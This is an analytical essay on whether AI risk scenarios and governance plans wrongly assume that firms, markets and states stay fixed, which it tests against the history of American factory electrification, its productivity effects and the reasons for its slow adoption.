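# Do AI risk scenarios wrongly assume that institutions stay the same? A test against the history of electrification

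## What does it mean for an AI scenario to hold institutions fixed?

An AI scenario describes how the world might develop as artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable. Government offices write scenarios to test their policies, researchers write them to work out what could go badly wrong, and economists write them, usually as equations, to estimate the effects on growth and wages. Many scenarios hold institutions fixed, which means that AI becomes far more capable while firms, markets, laws and states work roughly as they do now. Companies still hire staff and answer to shareholders, courts still enforce contracts, and states still tax and regulate.

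Holding institutions fixed is sometimes a harmless simplification, and sometimes the whole conclusion depends on it. History can help tell these cases apart. Electricity and computers were each a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that most of the economy came to use them, they kept improving, and they prompted further inventions among their users. Historians can trace which existing firms and laws changed after each technology arrived, and how long the changes took. By the usual account, factories took about forty years to reorganise around the electric motor, though recent evidence casts doubt on that figure. Such slow change supports holding institutions fixed in a scenario that covers two years, but changes that nobody foresaw are evidence against doing so in one that covers twenty.

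### The basic terms

Economists disagree about what an institution is. North (1991), in *Institutions*, gave the classic definition of institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life, both formal (constitutions, property rights) and informal (customs, taboos). Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defined them as systems of established social rules, and included firms and other organisations along with money, law and language. The wider definition suits the subject better because AI scenarios involve companies and agencies as well as rules. In this report, an *institution* is a lasting arrangement that organises what people do, such as the company, the labour market, a regulator, a court or a state.

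Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, borrows a distinction from the economist Masahiko Aoki between institutions as the rules of a game and institutions as the stable outcome that the players settle into. Institutions in the second sense can change without anybody rewriting the rules, because the players have new options. A scenario that keeps today's laws therefore does not necessarily hold today's institutions fixed. For example, a law that protects collective bargaining could survive word for word in a country where employers no longer needed the workers who bargain.

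A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to serious harm. A *governance plan* is a law, treaty, company policy or proposal that aims to reduce harm from AI. The *horizon* of either is the length of time it covers, which ranges from a few years to several decades.

### Stated, silent and relaxed assumptions

Some authors state what they hold constant. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could reinforce one another until they amount to a catastrophe. He assumes that the social and technical landscape around AI will resemble today's in important respects, and he specifies three. First, power remains spread among many humans and human institutions, including governments and corporations, so no single actor can defy the united opposition of everyone else. Second, change is slow enough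 for people to engage with it, at least if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions. Third, AI agents are common but do not pursue goals without limit. Bales does not argue for these assumptions, and he assesses the danger only for a future in which they hold.

Bales then abandons the assumptions partway through. When he turns to how the harms might end in catastrophe, he considers extreme concentration of power and a society in which AI systems make the central decisions, both of which contradict the assumptions. He says they were there to "constrain the initial scope of inquiries, not the conclusions reached". They therefore have to be true only at the outset, which makes them much easier to defend than they first appear. His wording is in some tension with this, since he states them as claims about "the coming decades", but he also notes that the model could be worth having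 even if they held only briefly.

Other authors make the same assumption without stating it, often because it has long been standard in their discipline. North complained in 1991 that much economic work on efficient markets took the political enforcement of property rights "as a given". Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) makes a similar complaint about economic models of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Such models typically start from secure property rights. But Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database maintained by a state or company, and that its enforcement depends on the state's monopoly on violence and its willingness to act as an independent enforcer. An economist who assumes stable property rights therefore also assumes a good deal about government,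 perhaps without noticing. Economists may assume in the same way that firms will stay as they are. In the economist Ronald Coase's theory, firms exist because coordinating people inside a hierarchy is sometimes cheaper than contracting with them in a market. AI may cut both costs, and nobody knows what size or shape of firm would result.

A reader replying under Kulveit's essay objected that it gave no clear example of a model whose conclusion fails once the hidden assumption is dropped. The reader thought that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, would survive. The objection is fair, because every author leaves out nearly everything, and showing an omission is not enough. But Kulveit has at least one good case. Some economists argue that human labour will keep its value through comparative advantage, because even a worker who is worse at every task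 can profitably do the tasks that a better worker has no time for. This relies on the better worker's time being scarce. If the better worker is software and its owner can start another copy, the scarcity largely disappears. The theorem remains true, but wages could still fall far below what a person can live on.

A third group of writers lets institutions change. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) calls it an "enormous blind spot" that AI safety considers AI's direct effects but neglects its indirect effects on the shape of institutions. Hammond compares AI with the internet. Around 2000, discussions of internet safety dealt with identity theft, cybercrime and the exploitation of children, but he thinks the internet's larger effects were on politics and culture. He expects the United States government of 2040 to look as different to people today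 as the government of the 1940s would have looked to people from before industrialisation. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the point to the state, arguing that AGI might push it towards despotic surveillance or leave it too weak to matter beside private actors with better AI.

Even scenarios in which institutions change a great deal must hold something fixed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines accounts of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over their institutions little by little as AI replaces them. He argues that these accounts hold the public's attitude constant. Societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and strikes, political movements and changes of heart hardly figure. His argument is sociological and does not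 estimate how strong such resistance would be, so it shows that these scenarios could unfold in more ways than the accounts describe, but not which way is likely. It also shows that letting "institutions" vary in general does not remove every fixed assumption, so it is more useful to ask which institution a scenario holds fixed, and for how long.

### When is it legitimate to hold things constant?

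Holding institutions fixed is a reasonable method, because anyone who wants to know the effect of one factor has to keep the others constant. It also lets planners test policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that leave out any policy intervention by the UK government. The office left it out so that departments could try out policies against the scenarios, not because it expects the government to do nothing until 2030. To see what difference a policy would make, a department needs to compare it with a future that doesn't already include it.

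The office also acknowledges the limits of this approach. It warns that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention, which the scenarios exclude. It keeps its main narratives to 2030 and adds only short notes on 2040, when it says outcomes are significantly more uncertain. One of its findings is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". That finding is a reason to intervene, but it becomes a poorly supported prediction if the condition is dropped.

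Kulveit makes a similar distinction in his essay. He accepts that an economist may model one part of the problem, state the assumptions and say where the model stops applying. He thinks things go wrong when people then cite the narrow result as a forecast of the whole, and summaries of the paper leave out the assumptions.

Even a carefully labelled scenario can go wrong in a second way. Holding a factor constant works best when the thing that varies does not affect it. A chemist can keep the temperature fixed while changing the pressure because the laboratory has a thermostat, but nothing comparable holds the labour market steady as AI becomes able to do more of the work. A scenario that assumes a fixed labour market changes a cause while freezing one of its effects, which makes less sense the longer the period it covers.

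The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, goes further and denies that there is any business-as-usual future to describe. *The future of AI*, its scenario document, sets out five scenarios with two endings each, some stopping in 2029 and others in 2032, and lists the baseline assumptions for each scenario. The think tank states its thesis with varying strength. In the scenario document, it calls non-disruptive futures "unlikely" and a few words later says that no business-as-usual scenario exists. Its press release is titled *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*.

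Its own scenarios support a weaker claim. In the mildest ending, AI progress stalls, investors pull out, and by 2029 most people regard AI as one more tool. Work and habits have changed, but the European Union, the large technology companies and ordinary employers still exist. In the most dramatic scenario, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030, and in one of its two endings most countries have a universal basic income by 2032 and something like a world government is forming. Whether institutions last in these scenarios depends mostly on how capable AI becomes. Recent evidence goes against the mild scenario, in which progress flattens out by late 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of work in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026.

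The Centre uses "business as usual" to mean a prediction that society will carry on much as before, and rejects that prediction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the phrase to mean a baseline. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual and under a scenario of pragmatic mitigations. For dangerous AI capabilities, the estimate was ten percentage points lower with mitigations, at 12%. The comparison does not assume that business as usual will happen, so the Centre's argument does not apply to it.

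### Four questions for any fixed institution

An assumption is *fragile* when it may well fail within the horizon and its failure would change the conclusion. Both parts are necessary. Four questions, put to each institution that an author keeps, are enough to establish whether an assumption is of this kind:

1. Does the conclusion depend on the institution?
2. Did its historical counterpart change when electricity or computers spread?
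3. How long did that take, relative to the horizon?
4. Does AI differ from the earlier technology in a way that alters the answer?

Asking the questions in this order saves work because the first one rules out many assumptions, as the reader who objected to Kulveit suspected. If a threat model would work equally well under a different company law, there is no need to examine what it assumes about company law. The second and third questions are historical, and their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Hammond cites an example from before electrification. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the United States federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 and found that it grew as railways and the telegraph reached new places, because politicians could now monitor distant officials. The technology took most of a century to change the state in this way.

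Most of the disagreement is over the fourth question. In explaining its method, the Centre for Future Generations says that the speed of AI progress, the use of AI to improve AI, and geopolitical uncertainty all "limit the utility of historical analogies". This is a serious objection, although the Centre uses such an analogy itself when its mildest ending compares the fall in AI investment to the dot-com bust. An analogy of limited use may still be the best evidence available, as long as we say where it fails. Hammond's mechanism helps with this. In a later part of *AI and Leviathan*, he argues that the costs of bargaining, finding information, monitoring and enforcement shape institutions. If AI reduces one of these costs much more than the telegraph or the computer did, we have a specific reason to expect faster change in the institutions that depend on it. Otherwise, the historical pace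 of change is the better guide.

### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much the time horizon matters. Suppose an institution has an even chance of changing within 25 years, a figure invented for this example, and that the chance is the same every year. The probability that it has changed after *t* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*t*/25). If AI makes change five times faster, 5 replaces 25 in the formula.

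| Time to an even chance of change | Changed within 3 years | Changed within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 8% | 43% |
| 5 years | 34% | 94% |

At the old pace, a three-year scenario can assume an institution stays the same with little risk, but over twenty years that assumption is about as likely to be wrong as right. At the faster pace, it is uncomfortably risky even over three years.

Most scenarios, however, rest on more than one institution. If eight assumptions each have an 8% chance of failing within three years, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.92^8, or about 49%. That is nearly as risky as relying on one such assumption for twenty-four years. Kulveit makes a similar calculation with more pessimistic inputs. If ten considerations could each overturn an analysis, and the usual view of each is 60% likely to be right, then all ten views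 are right in only 0.6% of cases. The conclusion would be true more often than that, since it can survive a false assumption or be right by luck.

Two assumptions in these calculations are unrealistic. The first is that institutions change at a constant rate. Hodgson argues that institutions reinforce themselves by forming people's habits, which in turn sustain the institution. Such an institution would probably resist pressure for a long time and then perhaps give way quickly, rather than have a steady 3% chance of changing each year. North held that institutions evolve incrementally, in which case there may be no single date on which one "changes" at all. The second unrealistic assumption is that AI would multiply the rate by five overnight. If the rate instead rose evenly to five times its old level over twenty years, the chance of change within the first three years would be about 10%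 rather than 34%, while the chance over the full twenty would still be 81%. Short-term estimates are therefore very sensitive to when the acceleration begins, and long-term estimates much less so.

Assuming independence is the worse of the two simplifications. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, chosen to be as independent as possible, and still had to throw out combinations that made no sense, such as an AI arms race without AI that speeds up AI research. Institutions depend on each other more than these factors do. Bales describes how unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and so weaken the state, and how a government busy with one emergency has little capacity left for the next, as happened in Britain during the Covid pandemic. In his model, a failing labour market makes a failing regulator more likely. If eight assumptions each have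 an 8% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as low as 8%, if they all fail together, or as high as 64%, if no two ever do. Links of the kind Bales describes bring the figure below the 49% that independence gives. They also mean that when one assumption fails, several others are likely to fail too, including any that a governance plan relies on as a backup.

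## How did electric power change the way factories worked?

American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, and by 1929 motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery. At first, motors simply replaced steam engines. Manufacturers later used them to rearrange their buildings, machines and work, and most of the benefit seems to have come from that. The standard account is Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which draws on engineering journals and the meetings of technical societies. These sources describe the shop floor closely, but many of the people Devine relied on sold or championed electrical equipment, so it helps that later studies have used factory and census records.

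### The steam-powered factory

In most steam-powered factories, one engine drove every machine. It turned a metal *line shaft*, usually about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter parallel shafts, and from those to the machines. In buildings with several floors, the belts passed through holes in the ceilings.

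Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, so materials often had to double back across the room. The whole network of shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. Fire could spread between floors through the belt holes, and some owners built costly enclosures around them. Operators spent much of their time filling the oilers that dripped onto the shafting, realigning the belts, and shortening and relacing them as the leather stretched.

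Turning the shafts also wasted power. In a longer report from 1982, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine cites estimates that the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. The range is so wide partly because friction stayed much the same whether the machines were busy or idle, so it used a larger share of the power on a slack day. Even heavy goods on the floor above could bend the joists and push the shafts out of line.

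### A motor in place of the engine

The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the engine with one or more large motors, which they belted to the existing shafts. Devine calls this arrangement electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The layout, the oiling, the belt holes and the path of materials through the mill did not change.

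Owners had good reasons to stop there. A small steam engine burned seven to ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one could burn as little as a pound and a half. A small workshop could therefore save money by buying electricity from a central station. A large mill could use distant water power, as Ponemah did from a dam upriver. Printers liked the motor's cleanliness and steady speed. The conversion also changed only the power source of a system that everybody already knew how to run. Devine argues that these firms were in effect looking for the cheapest way to turn a line shaft, so they overlooked most of what a motor could do.

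### Group drive

In *group drive*, one motor turns a short shaft that drives several machines. The engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt it in 1891, because a long shaft used power even for machines that nobody was running. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large example. It had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, an average of about 120 feet per motor.

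Wires turn corners much more easily than shafts, so a workshop could now face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts. Manufacturers grouped related machines in specialised departments, so materials had less far to travel. Many also moved the steam plant, which now generated electricity, into the basement or a separate building. Without holes for belts, they could put production in fireproof rooms, and many paid less for fire insurance as a result. A breakdown now stopped only one group of machines, but the short shafts still needed belts and oil.

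The Columbia Mills Company, which began building a cotton mill in South Carolina in 1893, adopted group drive while solving a different problem, how to get power to the mill. Its engineer had put the mill on a bluff about 600 feet from the canal that was to power it, which made mechanical transmission difficult, according to the National Park Service. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both offered to generate electricity at the canal and turn the mill's line shafts with large motors. Sidney Paine of General Electric instead proposed seventeen 65-horsepower motors, each driving a group of machines. The motors would hang from the ceiling and run on alternating current, which avoided a kind of sparking that was dangerous in air full of lint. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

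Devine considers Paine's proposal important because it implied that electricity could improve production as a whole. Local records suggest a more modest change. According to the South Carolina State Museum, which now occupies the building, the floor plan for the equipment was already complete and left no room for the motors, so they went on the ceiling. A period article about another South Carolina mill, which insulators.info reproduces as *Pelzer Transmission Line*, mentions motors connected directly to the shafting "in the same manner as at the Columbia, S. C., mills". Columbia therefore still used shafts, in a layout that had not been designed around electricity. The motors themselves were a success, and the museum reports that they were still in perfect working order when the mill retired them in 1927. Their number is uncertain, since South Carolina Public Radio's *"C" is for Columbia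 Mills* (2018) gives fourteen.

### Unit drive

*Unit drive* gives each machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine, and does away with the overhead shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less carrying between steps. They could also move one machine without disturbing the others. With the space overhead clear, they could run travelling cranes anywhere in the plant. One speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 said that getting a heavy piece in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. Portable electric tools also helped, because workers could take them to a large piece instead of moving it.

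The buildings also changed. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter, and some added skylights. The air was cleaner without moving belts to stir up greasy dust. Owners could extend a plant without rehanging shafts. The historian E. B. Kapstein believes this was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Waterbury, Connecticut, switched to unit drive. Plants needed much less maintenance, and a failed motor stopped only its own machine.

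The US Government Printing Office had fitted its presses with individual motors by the end of the 1890s, and its chief electrician, W. H. Tapley, published careful measurements. With thirteen presses running, group drive used 0.553 watt-hours per printed impression and unit drive used 0.485, a saving of 12%. With only five running, group drive used over 0.83 watt-hours while unit drive still used 0.485, a saving of about 42%.

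Tapley nevertheless thought that a 15% rise in the pressroom's output, which he valued at $45,000, made the power saving "dwindle into insignificance". Removing the shafts had also freed enough space for forty more presses in the same building. Devine does not say whether the 15% includes their output. If it does, part of the gain came from buying more machines, though the office might not have had room for them with the shafts in place.

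### Why cheaper power mattered so little

According to Devine, fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The total cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, was probably about 5%. Group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal than a steam engine and line shafts. At best, then, switching to group drive cut a manufacturer's total costs by a quarter of 3%, or 0.75%.

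Unit drive was even harder to justify as a way to save on power, because it often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. The machines in a group rarely all ran at full load at once, so a shared motor only had to meet their average demand plus a safety margin. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Savings on shafting sometimes paid for the extra motors, but unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install.

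Yet managers reported large gains in output. Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor who had also co-founded a motor manufacturer, summarised their reports in 1901. He said output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Devine quotes this figure when discussing unit drive, but Crocker was describing electric driving in general.

A sample budget shows why a gain of this kind outweighed any saving on coal. Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year to make 100,000 items. The figures below are invented, except that the energy cost is at the top of Devine's range and the total cost of driving machinery is one twentieth of the budget.

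| Yearly cost | Line shafts | Energy bill cut by 25% | Unit drive, output up 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $50,000 | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| Wages | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Energy | $3,000 | $2,250 | $3,750 |
| Motors, shafts and upkeep | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| Buildings, machines, management | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $99,250 | $115,750 |
| Articles made | 100,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 |
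| Cost per article | $1.00 | $0.993 | $0.926 |

Cutting the energy bill by a quarter saves less than a cent per article, and even free energy would save only three cents. Rearranging the machines saves more than seven cents, even though the last column assumes that each article takes as much energy as before and adds $2,500 a year for extra motors. The extra 25,000 articles need more materials and energy, but no more wages, buildings or management. If the energy bill in the last column tripled, an article would still cost slightly less than with line shafts. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power.

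The example assumes that the factory can sell 25% more goods. If it can't, the owner can only benefit by cutting workers or machines. An analyst who valued electricity assuming that factories would keep their layout would have arrived at the second column and missed about nine tenths of the saving.

### Do factory records support the managers?

The managers' reports are not a fair sample, since a firm that gained nothing from its motors had little reason to tell a technical society about them. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides a better test. It uses reports that North Carolina collected from its manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, covering 714 cotton mills, and compares the changes in mills that electrified with the changes in those that did not.

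Electrification raised output per worker by about 10%. It also raised *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all measured inputs combined (here labour, capital and power), by about 9%. Since the two figures are so close, extra machinery and power can explain only a little of the gain in output per worker. Damron attributes much of the rest to rearranged factories. This is an inference, because the state did not ask mills about their layout or whether they used group or unit drive. He did find evidence against two other explanations. Electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts, and they did not make noticeably more valuable goods from their cotton.

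Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills that had none. Those that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that electricity raised output per worker only with *complementary investment*, meaning the spending on buildings, skills, methods and organisation that a new technology needs. However, the comparison is between different mills, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

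A 10% gain is well below what Crocker reported. In the budget above, it would reduce the cost of an article by two cents instead of seven, which is still more than twice the saving from cheaper energy. Outside textiles, Damron matched 1,140 plants between 1915 and 1920 and found that electrification raised output per worker by roughly 25%. That agrees with Crocker, but the estimate is imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from about 6% to 46%.

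Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, give cheap power a larger role. They compared industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in counties near hydroelectric plants and in counties further away. Productivity grew faster in the high-energy industries near the plants, and they think this may have been largely a direct result of cheaper energy. If Devine's cost range is right, that is hard to believe of a typical factory but more plausible for the industries that used the most energy. They too found signs of reorganisation, including more capital per worker and a different mix of jobs.

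### Tasks, skills and supervision

Unit drive freed machine operators from oiling and belt repair, and let them change a machine's speed without leaving their work. Labourers probably had less to carry. This could save a good deal of money, because handling materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate that Damron cites. In the cotton mills he studied, electrification raised the number of spindles per worker by about 7%. Workers may have had time for more spindles because they did less fetching and carrying, or managers may have demanded more of them. In the 1920s textile workers complained of a "stretch-out", in which managers pushed them to tend more machines.

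Researchers disagree about which workers benefited. In the cotton mills, electrification raised the highest wage by about 4.5% for men and about 3% for women, but did not change the lowest wages. Because the highest wage rose for women too, the increase probably did not come merely from hiring a well-paid electrician. Damron concludes that electricity favoured skilled workers and replaced some unskilled ones.

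Fiszbein and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Where electricity spread fastest, craftsmen became a smaller share of the workforce and low-skilled production workers a larger one, and they judge that the new jobs paid less on balance. They cite an 1899 patent for a glass-making machine whose inventor promised to "dispense with a number of skilled workmen". Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, reports that workers in the middle of the skill range lost out to those at both ends. Demand fell for jobs that relied on dexterity, while demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills rose relative to demand for manual skills.

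The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Damron had only the highest and lowest wages in each cotton mill, so he could not have seen middle-wage work shrink. Fiszbein and colleagues counted general labourers and machine operatives together as low-skilled production workers. That group could have grown even as factories employed fewer people to carry materials, if they hired enough people to tend machines. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020) offers some support for this, finding that electrification raised the share of operatives in the average county by 3.5 percentage points between 1910 and 1940. But electrification also reduced the share of farmers by 2.9 points, so part of the increase may reflect people leaving farming rather than changes inside factories.

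The dispute over pay is harder to resolve. Damron found that electrification raised average wages by about 17% in the non-textile plants he matched, which doesn't fit well with a shift towards worse jobs. But a plant's average wage can also rise because it hires different people, and he could not follow individual workers.

There is much less evidence on supervision. Gray found growing demand for planning and people skills, which would make sense if factories needed more foremen, schedulers and clerks. Fiszbein and colleagues found a wider variety of occupations from 1910 onwards, and a factory with more kinds of job probably takes more coordinating. Neither finding shows how closely foremen watched the workers or who set the pace of the machines.

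## How long did factory electrification take, and what delayed it?

American manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883, but motors did not supply most of the power for their machines until the late 1910s. Historians have usually attributed this delay to the difficulty of rebuilding factories around the new technology. Recent studies suggest that many factories changed quickly once they could get cheap electricity, so the power supply may have caused more of the delay. If reorganising a firm takes decades in itself, we should expect firms to be slow to adapt to other technologies too, but a delay caused by a lack of cheap electricity might not recur with them.

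### The spread of the electric motor

Devine used earlier census-based estimates to work out how much of the horsepower driving factory machinery came from each source. Internal combustion engines and steam turbines account for most of the remainder.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | just under 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
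| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |

Steam power kept growing for longer than these percentages suggest. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors and 4 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machines directly. The steam total began to fall only after 1909, and it was still almost 7 million horsepower in 1929. Many owners had therefore bought new steam engines well after electric drive was proven, and they had good reason to keep using them.

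By the end of the period, electricity's share of the work was probably smaller than the percentages suggest, because unit drive needed much more motor capacity than group drive. Suppose two identical factories each need 100 horsepower to turn their shafts. If one switches to unit drive and installs 500 horsepower of motors, electricity makes up 83% of their combined capacity but does half the work.

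Nobody collected statistics on how many factories used each kind of drive, but Devine gives good reasons to think that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War. Horsepower per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in ten years, as it would if factories were replacing shared motors with individual ones. Engineers were still debating the two systems in 1926, when F. H. Penney of General Electric thought that individual motors seemed to predominate in newly installed equipment but still recommended group drive for many purposes. In 1919, then, a good part of the electrified half of American industry probably still drove its machines through shafts.

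### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Productivity gains took even longer to appear. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David remarked that people in 1900 might well have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He had a similar puzzle about computers in mind, and he argued that an economy needs a long transition before it can make full use of such a technology.

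The delay appears in the productivity figures that David and Wright (1999) give in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity would take about a century to double at the 0.7% they give for 1889 to 1909, but thirteen years at the 5.3% they give for the 1920s. Growth fell to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937.

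During the surge, productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main manufacturing industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the 1910s. David and Wright think growth in the 1920s was like yeast, rising evenly, rather than like mushrooms, popping up here and there, a comparison they borrow from the economist Arnold Harberger. Such even growth suggests a cause common to most industries. Factories also began to get more output from their capital. The ratio of capital to output fell in fifteen of seventeen industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all seventeen between 1899 and 1909. Lighter buildings, fewer shafts and a faster flow of materials would all have lowered this ratio.

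### Why owners waited

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. The budget in the previous section shows why these could hold back even a large improvement. An article cost $1.00 to make with line shafts and about 93 cents with unit drive. Suppose that $12,000 of the old factory's $100,000 yearly cost is interest and depreciation on buildings and machines that nobody else would buy. The owner bears that cost whether or not the factory runs, so keeping it running costs only 88 cents per article. A new electric factory would have to earn back its full 93 cents. The owner does best to keep the old factory until it wears out, although anyone starting from nothing should build an electric one.

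Some owners could avoid this choice by rearranging their machines inside the same walls, as the Government Printing Office did. But getting the full benefit often required a different building, because unit drive worked best on a single long floor and many older buildings had several storeys. Most machines were also unsuitable at first because toolmakers had built them to run from a belt. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a "complete re-design" of machines solely for electric motors. By that year, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range for unit drive. According to Devine, a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

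Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the manufacturers generated themselves, so they had to buy a generating plant as well as the motors. By 1919, 57% ran on purchased power. Utilities had adopted steam turbines, which were cheaper per unit of power the larger they were, and new rules and sources of finance had helped utilities build regional networks. David and Wright note that the real price of utilities' electricity fell substantially after 1914–1917. Some utilities also gave technical help. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them without charge.

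Labour became scarcer at about the same time. More than a million European immigrants had arrived each year in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and Congress restricted it in the early 1920s. After 1920, hourly industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Managers therefore had more to gain from using fewer people to carry materials. They also became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left their jobs. David and Wright think these changes suited electrified factories, where an unreliable worker could disrupt a good deal of production.

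In the 1920s, the industries with the largest gains in output per worker also tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital. This fits better with reorganisation, though it doesn't prove that electricity was the cause. If employers had merely responded to high wages by replacing workers with machines, we would expect output per worker to rise and output per unit of capital to fall.

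Lastly, the 1920s were a good time to invest. Manufacturers were building many new plants, and each could have wiring and a suitable layout from the start. David and Wright treat the boom as helping the other changes along. They do not estimate how much each cause contributed, and the effects are hard to separate in national figures because cheap power, expensive labour and heavy investment arrived within a few years of one another.

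Britain provides a partial test, because it had only some of these conditions. Real wages jumped there too, but Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Growth in manufacturing productivity rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and it was faster after 1929 than before. British factories caught up quite fast, using electric power about as widely as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but their productivity never surged as America's had. David and Wright suggest that schools were part of the reason. American employers could hire growing numbers of high-school graduates who adapted readily to new routines, while in Britain apprenticeship was declining and little had replaced it. The comparison is rough, since Britain also had an overvalued currency and shrinking export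 markets in the 1920s.

### Faster change near cheap power

Fiszbein and colleagues challenge the idea that factories needed decades to adapt. They built a dataset of 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas, covering between a third and a half of American manufacturing at ten-year intervals from 1890 to 1940. Electrified factories probably differed from others in more than their use of electricity, so a simple comparison could be misleading. The researchers instead relied on how much power a manufacturer's industry had needed before electrification and how far the factory was from a source of cheap electricity, both of which were largely outside the manufacturer's control.

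They measured an industry's need for power by its horsepower per unit of output across the whole country in 1890. For access to cheap electricity, they used a 1912 census map of hydroelectric stations with at least 1,000 horsepower of water power, and recorded whether any station lay within 70 kilometres of the centre of a county. They took this distance from the data, because the advantage in electricity prices and use disappeared at about 70 kilometres. Manufacturers further away still paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour in 1947, roughly half the average price. In words, their equation is:

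productivity growth since 1890 = γ × (industry's energy intensity) × (1 if near hydropower, otherwise 0) + industry effect + county effect + error

The regression is estimated separately for each census year. The industry effect removes anything that helped one industry everywhere, such as a new machine, and the county effect removes anything that helped all the industries in one place, such as a good harbour. The remaining coefficient, γ, shows whether industries that needed a lot of power did especially well near hydropower.

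In a made-up example, productivity near a hydroelectric station rises by 30% in a high-energy industry and by 15% in a low-energy one. Far from any station, the figures are 22% and 17%. The high-energy industry leads by 15 points near the station and by 5 points far from one, so the estimated benefit is 10 points. This result can't come from high-energy industries growing faster everywhere or from a general advantage of being near a river.

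In the real data, the comparison is between an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity and one at the 25th. Being near hydropower added about 4% to the productivity gap between them by 1900 and 10 to 11% by 1920. The gap then stayed about the same until 1940. There was no sign of this effect in 1880, before factories had electricity, which makes it less likely that these places had always favoured high-energy industries.

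The gain by 1920 is better established than the very early one. The hydropower map dates from 1912, so some of the stations on it may not have been running in 1900. When the researchers used only the 44 stations that existed in 1900, the estimates became much noisier but still showed gains by 1920. The estimates also imply that 1% more electric horsepower relative to output raised labour productivity by 1.5%. If that were right, doubling a factory's electric power would almost triple its output per worker, far more than factory records show. Hydropower may have raised productivity in other ways, or the link between distance and electricity use may be too loosely estimated to support that calculation.

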